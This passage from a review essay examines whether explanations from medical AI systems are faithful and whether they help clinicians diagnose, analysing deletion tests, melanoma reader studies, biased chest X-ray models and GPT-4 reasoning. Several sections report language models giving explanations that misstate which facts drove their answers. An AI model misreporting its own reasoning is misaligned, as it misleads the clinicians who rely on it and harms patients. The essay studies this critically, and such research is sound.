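2. It gives 0 to claims that have no basis in the patient's data or don't help to explain the prediction.
3. It groups the remaining claims by criterion and scores each group 1 for a complete match, 0.5 for a partial match or 0 for none.
4. It gives each claim the best score among its groups, then averages the scores of all the claims.

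Suppose an explanation of a sepsis prediction makes five claims. Two match criteria completely, one matches partially, one is irrelevant and one mentions distress that nobody recorded. The score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.5.

Havaldar and colleagues tested six language models that were current in January 2026, using four kinds of prompt. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.77 for gallbladder surgery, 0.22 to 0.68 for cardiac arrest and 0.30 to 0.56 for sepsis. Models that predicted more accurately did not consistently score higher.

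These scores measure agreement with experts, which is a kind of plausibility. Havaldar and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quality, but their procedure doesn't test it, because they never change the patient's data to see whether the prediction changes. A language model that listed every textbook sign of sepsis in the patient's record could score 1 whatever its prediction depended on. If the prediction depended on which ward the patient was in, an accurate explanation would score 0. A low score could therefore reflect a poor explanation or an accurate explanation of a prediction made for a poor reason.

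Asking for an explanation can change the answer. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on classifying everyday pictures, first with no explanation and then with increasingly formal ones. Accuracy was 93.8% with no explanation and 90.1% when the models had to justify the answer with statements in the kind of logic used for ontologies. The drop is only about 15 of 416 answers, so it may not generalise. But a hospital that tested a model without explanations and then switched them on would be using a slightly different system from the one it tested.

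### Removing the facts that a model cites

A researcher can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by removing a fact the explanation cites and asking the question again. If the answer stays the same, the fact may not have mattered. In 2025, Matton and colleagues did this, using a second language model to rewrite each question so that it still read naturally. They found that some explanations of medical answers misstated which facts had influenced the answer.

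*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) used a simpler version on six language models and 150 questions based on the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and cited up to five clinical concepts as its reasons. Bolla and colleagues deleted each concept from the question in turn, and the answer changed for only 23.3% of them. MedGemma, which Google adapted to medicine, had the most correct answers (87%), but its answers changed at a typical rate (23%). Deleting symptoms changed the answer least often, 19.2% of the time.

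The 23.3% does not measure how many explanations were true, because the deletion test can miss concepts that the model used. If a question mentions crushing chest pain, a typical heart trace and a high troponin level, a model could use all three to diagnose a heart attack. Deleting any one of them would still leave enough evidence for the diagnosis, so the test would count all three as irrelevant. This overlap probably also explains why deleting a cited concept changed 21% of correct answers but 40% of incorrect ones, a result that Bolla and colleagues call a paradox. Easy questions tend to contain several clues to the same disease, and models usually answer them correctly.

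Other features of the test could make the figure too high. When Bolla and colleagues put the same question to each model ten times, OpenBioLLM was the least consistent, giving matching answers only 73% of the time. If they used the same random setting for the deletions, chance alone could account for its whole score of 28%. Some of the cited concepts were also conclusions rather than facts in the question. In their worked example, about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, they count "DiGeorge syndrome" as a concept that changed the answer when deleted, but the case as they summarise it never mentions that diagnosis. It would also help to delete facts that the model did not cite. If those deletions changed the answer just as often, a doctor could not learn from the explanation which facts mattered to the answer.

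They also asked GPT-4o-mini the same questions repeatedly, which gives evidence that doesn't depend on deletions. Its answers matched 92% of the time, but two of its lists of reasons for the same question shared on average only 13% of their concepts. Some of the difference may be in wording, but a doctor who reads one such list shouldn't assume that it gives the reasons for the answer.

These six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text so that their own prediction changed, and each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-percentage-point rise in how often the edit worked. However, the tasks were not medical, and the test measures a different ability. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models on clinical questions, points out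 that knowing what would change an answer is a different ability from correctly stating what supports it, and that a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

Checking explanations against a model's written reasoning may also become harder, because models increasingly solve problems without any visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues (November 2026) found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

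### Clinical prose about another model's prediction

Some developers use a language model only to put another model's explanation into prose, as in the NEURON system. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) does this for a random forest that predicts diabetes from a few measurements. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the forest's outputs for similar patients, estimates how much each measurement contributed. The language model then writes an explanation using passages from a medical reference work.

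Unlike LIME's numbers, the prose can mix statements about the disease with statements about the forest. For example, LIME might give blood glucose the largest contribution, and the language model might add that high glucose is a sign that the body is failing to use insulin. That is true of diabetes, but the forest has no information about insulin use beyond its few measurements. A doctor can't easily tell which sentences describe the forest and which describe the disease. Developers could reduce the confusion by printing the two kinds of sentence separately, and a program could check that the description of the forest names the same measurements as LIME, in the same order.

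In a second mode, the language model makes its own prediction from the patient's data and explains it. The system shows this explanation only if the prediction matches the forest's, to guard against invented or misleading text. The forest was right for 75% of test patients and the language model for 71%, and they agreed on 82%.

Those three figures are enough to work out how much protection this gives. There are only two possible answers, so when the models disagree, exactly one is right. Both were therefore right for 64% of patients and both were wrong for 18%. When they agreed, they were right 78% of the time, hardly better than the forest alone. In the other 22% of those cases, a doctor would see a wrong prediction with a fluent medical explanation beneath it. Even when both were right, they could have had different reasons, and the explanation would then describe the language model's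 reasons at best, not the forest's.

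## Whether explanations in clinical terms improve clinicians' decisions

A doctor can reject a wrong prediction and the fluent explanation that comes with it. To find out how often doctors do this, researchers can show clinicians a model's answers with and without explanations and count the correct diagnoses. Few have done this with explanations in clinical terms. The review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explaining skin-cancer AI, of which 17 used images as explanations and only eight used text built on concepts that dermatologists know. Trepan Reloaded had a user study, but its volunteers weren't clinicians. The fullest evidence comes from the group that built the melanoma model.

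### Melanoma diagnosis with and without explanations

To train their system, Chanda and colleagues asked 14 dermatologists to annotate 3,611 photographs of melanomas and nevi, using the group's own list of dermoscopic criteria. The dermatologists knew each diagnosis, and they picked the criteria that justified it and outlined where on the lesion each one appeared. One of them annotated every photograph, and the other 13 annotated 200 to 300 lesions each. When they picked different criteria for the same lesion, the training data included all of them.

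The system therefore learned from justifications that people wrote when they already knew the diagnosis. A dermatologist who knows that a lesion is a melanoma will look for signs of melanoma, and may accept a faint one that they would otherwise have dismissed.

The researchers then tested the system with 116 clinicians, all but one of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training. Each clinician diagnosed the same 15 photographs in three rounds at least two weeks apart. In the first round they worked alone, and in the second they saw the system's diagnosis. In the third they also saw its explanation, which named a criterion, described the evidence as "strong" or "some", and outlined the relevant part of the lesion. The researchers didn't tell the clinicians that the photographs were repeated.

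| | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 10) | lower than with AI | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the system's diagnosis (1 to 10) | | 6.7 | 7.0 |

(The averages for confidence and trust combine figures that Chanda and colleagues give separately for predictions the system was sure and unsure about.)

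The AI's diagnosis clearly helped, but the further gain from the explanation could easily be due to chance. With explanations, 52 clinicians did better than before, 34 did worse and 30 did the same.

Confidence and trust did rise, and the increases are unlikely to be due to chance. Chanda and colleagues reported increases of 12% and 18%, but the averages rose by only about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, an increase of 3.5%. The larger percentages probably come from averaging the percentage change for each photograph, which exaggerates rises. If a clinician's trust goes from 4 to 8 on one photograph and from 8 to 4 on another, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25% even though the clinician's average trust is unchanged.

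More trust in the system is good only if it is warranted. When the system was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them. This rise could also be due to chance, but each clinician saw only about three wrong predictions, so a rise as large as 11 percentage points is also consistent with the data. If the system was wrong on 19% of the photographs, the published figures imply that agreement with its correct answers rose too, from about 80% to 82%. Clinicians may simply have become more willing to follow the system. Because it was usually right, this would have raised their accuracy a little even if the explanations didn't help them tell its correct answers from its wrong ones.

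Clinicians who took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy gained the most from the explanations. Those who rarely used a dermatoscope had the highest accuracy with the plain AI, and their accuracy fell the most when explanations were added. The link with experience was weak, but it makes sense that explanations in specialist terms would help people who use those terms.

### Tracking dermatologists' eyes

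*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's second experiment. The new system was more accurate (86.5% on test images from the same sources, compared with 81% for the old one) and showed only the explanation it was most confident about. The 76 dermatologists no longer had to rate their trust or confidence. Each diagnosed 16 photographs, half of them melanomas, first with only the system's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with its explanations too.

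The 76 dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, and this time the difference was statistically significant. The gain amounts to less than half an extra photograph classified correctly per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. A true gain of one or two percentage points would fit both studies.

Both share a weakness, however, because the dermatologists all saw the explanations last, on photographs they had already diagnosed. The researchers cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly, so few are likely to have recognised a particular lesion. But the dermatologists could still have improved through practice or paid more attention the second time, and no comparison group saw the diagnoses without explanations twice.

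The eye tracker counted fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one point for a fraction of a second. Researchers treat more fixations as a sign of greater mental effort.

| | AI diagnosis | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist agreed with the system | 14.2 fixations | 16.7 |
| Dermatologist disagreed | 19.6 | 22.7 |

Disagreeing with the system took more effort than agreeing, and the explanations did not reduce that effort. The two or three additional fixations in the right-hand column may only reflect that there was more on the screen to look at. Chanda and colleagues also analysed the wrong predictions separately and found no significant difference between the two rounds, so there is no sign that the explanations made dermatologists look harder at the predictions that most needed scrutiny.

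This time the researchers found no link between experience and benefit, perhaps because they measured experience by years in dermatology instead of involvement in dermoscopy. Other work suggests the opposite of the 2024 result. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts showed no clear benefit. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), Xu and colleagues found that explanations of skin diagnoses made lay people more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

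Most of the benefit in these studies came from the AI's answer, and the same was true in a study of heat maps for brain scans. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes this study, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map.

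### A model with a deliberate bias

Doctors would need explanations most when the model is bad, but none of these experiments set out to test that case. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

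Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI and then six with it. An ordinary model made the predictions for three of the six, and a model the researchers had trained to be biased made them for the other three. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians would also see explanations. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

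| | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model harmed clinicians' decisions far more than the ordinary model helped them, and the explanations undid little of that harm. The improvement of about two points in the bottom row could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

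These explanations were heat maps, though, not statements in clinical terms. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the map for the age-biased model highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. One of the researchers told Axios, in *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), that another biased model linked heart failure with being overweight and that its map highlighted body fat. To catch the fault in the age-biased model, a clinician had to notice that the colour lay over a collarbone, guess that the model was responding to bone density, and realise that bone density was a proxy for age. Kovalerchuk and colleagues would say that the clinician had to supply every concept in the explanation.

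The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on heat maps, but it doesn't show how clinicians would have reacted to an explanation such as "the patient's age raised the estimate for pneumonia". They wouldn't have had to guess what the model was using, but they might still have accepted the prediction, because older people do get pneumonia more often and obesity does make heart failure more likely. The models gave these facts far too much weight, and naming a factor in clinical terms doesn't show the reader how much weight is too much.

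### The language of radiology reports

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heat maps with explanations in clinical language. The model learned to write from sentences in real radiology reports, so its explanations mentioned the location, size and severity of findings, as a radiologist's would. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays with the AI's suggestions: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a text explanation and 20 with both. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

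Over all the X-rays, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. But this average hides two effects that cancel out.

| AI's suggestion | Comparison | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | text compared with heat map | −6.2 points |
| Wrong | text compared with both together | −7.3 points |
| Right, but with a poor explanation | text compared with heat map | +6.6 points |
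| Right, but with a poor explanation | text compared with both together | +5.7 points |

Text alone made participants more likely to agree with the system, whether or not they should have. They also liked text alone best and heat maps least. They thought the system was 17% less accurate with heat maps than with text, although the same network made all the predictions.

Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, accurate explanations misled participants most, making them about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. In one example, the system wrongly suggested bleeding into the lungs' air sacs, but the radiologists rated its explanations highly. An explanation can be accurate even when the diagnosis is wrong because the same cloudy patch on an X-ray can have several causes.

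An explanation in clinical terms can support a wrong diagnosis with a true observation that also fits other diseases. A doctor who checks the observation will find that it is correct and may be reassured. The doctor also has to ask what else could cause the same sign, and an explanation of a single diagnosis doesn't prompt the doctor to do so. This is a serious problem for the argument that domain terms let doctors catch mistakes, which depends on wrong answers coming with wrong reasons, such as an atypical pigment network where the network is regular.

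Text and heat maps worked well together when a good explanation came with a right suggestion or a poor explanation came with a wrong one. In those cases, participants who saw both were right 6.3 percentage points more often than with no explanation, and 7.1 points more often than with text alone. Perhaps the heat map let them check the text against the image. The melanoma system also combined words with an outline on the photograph, so we can't tell from the dermatology results how much the words contributed.

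### Reasoning and citations from language models

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, all of which diagnosed the same 20 published cases. One group had no AI. Each of the other three saw GPT-4's answers in a different form: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

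The radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, by 12.2 percentage points over those without AI and 7.2 points over those who saw the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors.

Their own figures for wrong diagnoses give this little support:

| | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
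| Plain diagnosis | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases in which the accompanying explanation was right and cases in which it was wrong.)

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning resisted wrong advice better than those who saw the list of five, which led many astray, but no better than those who saw almost no explanation. They also had better advice to follow, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain answer. The reasoning group's advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. It was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in all three forms or wrong in all three, although that left fewer cases in which the form could matter.

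When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, the quality of its reasoning hardly affected whether the radiologists followed it. They did so 91% of the time when the reasoning was correct and 94% when it contained errors. They may have recognised the right diagnosis themselves and not needed the reasoning. Either way, they don't seem to have rejected diagnoses because of faulty steps.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without them. By the earlier formula for catching and overriding mistakes, changes like these would raise average accuracy for any system that is right more than about a third of the time, so a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that an explanation helps people judge the advice.

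A textbook passage is also an explanation in the field's own terms, written by an expert. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a system that answers written dermatology questions and shows the guideline and textbook passages it used. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then read CORA's answer, judged whether each passage supported it, and answered again.

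Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. What they did depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one passage supported CORA:

| | Some passage seemed to support CORA | No passage did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

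The bottom row is alarming, but it covers only 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't control which passages looked supportive. A physician who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have judged the passages more supportive, in which case the passages didn't cause the change of mind. Chanda and colleagues think physicians often mistook a passage on the right topic for one that proved the answer. For example, a passage about the right disease can be accurate but irrelevant to the choice between two treatments.

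The passages seem to have carried some useful information. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians saw support for its answer and on 66% of the others, so it was sensible to doubt an unsupported answer.

### Counting ratings instead of mistakes

Many studies of explanations don't measure diagnoses. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, who preferred a written report combined with a box drawn on the image. Most (88%) said it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis, but half of the participants trusted the survey's false diagnoses. The physicians in Kayser and colleagues' experiment also preferred the text that misled them most.

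Doctors can't reliably report how an explanation affects them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes a 2024 experiment by Prinster and colleagues. Radiologists were more accurate, and more willing to take the AI's advice, when its explanation pointed to features of the patient's own X-ray than when it compared the X-ray with typical examples, but they were largely unaware of the difference. The paper also cites earlier work in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway. *AI Consilium* (2026) mentions a study in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

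Better-designed experiments are scarce. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. The participants in one of the strongest studies weren't medical experts.

The experiments that do count diagnoses take place on a screen, where mistakes don't harm patients. Half of the lesions in the eye-tracking study were melanomas, whereas most moles that dermatologists see in a clinic are obviously harmless. Doctors who expect more disease diagnose it more often, so an explanation could affect their decisions differently in practice. The dermatologists also couldn't touch the skin, ask how long the mole had been there or order a biopsy.

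GPT-4's step-by-step answers were wrong in only four of the 20 cases, so the 30% figure for following wrong answers depends heavily on those four cases. The dermatology studies used whatever mistakes the melanoma system happened to make, and none of them gave clinicians dermoscopic explanations from a network that relied on rulers in the images.

### How far doctors agree on the terms

A dermatologist can check the claim that a lesion has an atypical pigment network only if dermatologists broadly agree on which networks are atypical. In the first round of the 2024 study, the clinicians chose criteria from the list to justify their own diagnoses, which let Chanda and colleagues measure how well their choices matched. They used the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

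overlap = 2 × criteria both people chose / (criteria the first chose + criteria the second chose).

If one clinician chooses three criteria and another chooses two, and they have one in common, the overlap is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4. The overlap averaged 0.28 over 5,165 pairs of clinicians looking at the same photograph, and 0.27 between the system and a clinician. The system therefore agreed with clinicians about as much as they agreed with each other, but agreement was low in both cases. Chanda and colleagues describe this as strong alignment, which overstates it.

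The figure probably overstates the disagreement. The list has separate criteria for melanomas and nevi, so two clinicians who made different diagnoses would usually have no criteria in common. When the system and a clinician both diagnosed melanoma, their overlap was 0.46. Two people can also see the same signs but mention different ones, because someone who has found two clear signs of melanoma may not bother to list a third. A direct test would be to ask several dermatologists whether a particular sign is present.

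Even with a good test, people may use the same list of terms differently. One of the criteria for nevi was "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma. One annotator chose it for most of the nevi, and it became the system's most common explanation for a nevus. Many of the clinicians disagreed with it. The term is also hard to check by looking, because it applies only if the lesion isn't a melanoma, which is what the clinician is trying to determine.

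When both the system and the clinician diagnosed melanoma, clinicians also trusted the system somewhat more if its criteria overlapped with the ones they had chosen (a correlation of 0.23). But a doctor learns little from an explanation that repeats the doctor's own reasons. With nevi, the correlation was slightly negative, possibly because of the "melanoma simulator" explanations.

Disagreement about when a term applies limits how much a doctor can improve an explanation by checking it. Suppose a system is right about whether a sign is present in 90% of lesions and a dermatologist is right in 75%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 30% of lesions, and the system will be right in three quarters of those. A dermatologist who corrected the system every time they disagreed would make its explanations worse. If the dermatologist is right in 95% of lesions instead, they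 will disagree on only 14%, and the dermatologist will be right in about two thirds of those. A doctor could safely overrule a system that was wrong about whether a photograph contains a ruler, because almost anyone can tell, but overruling it about an atypical pigment network is riskier.
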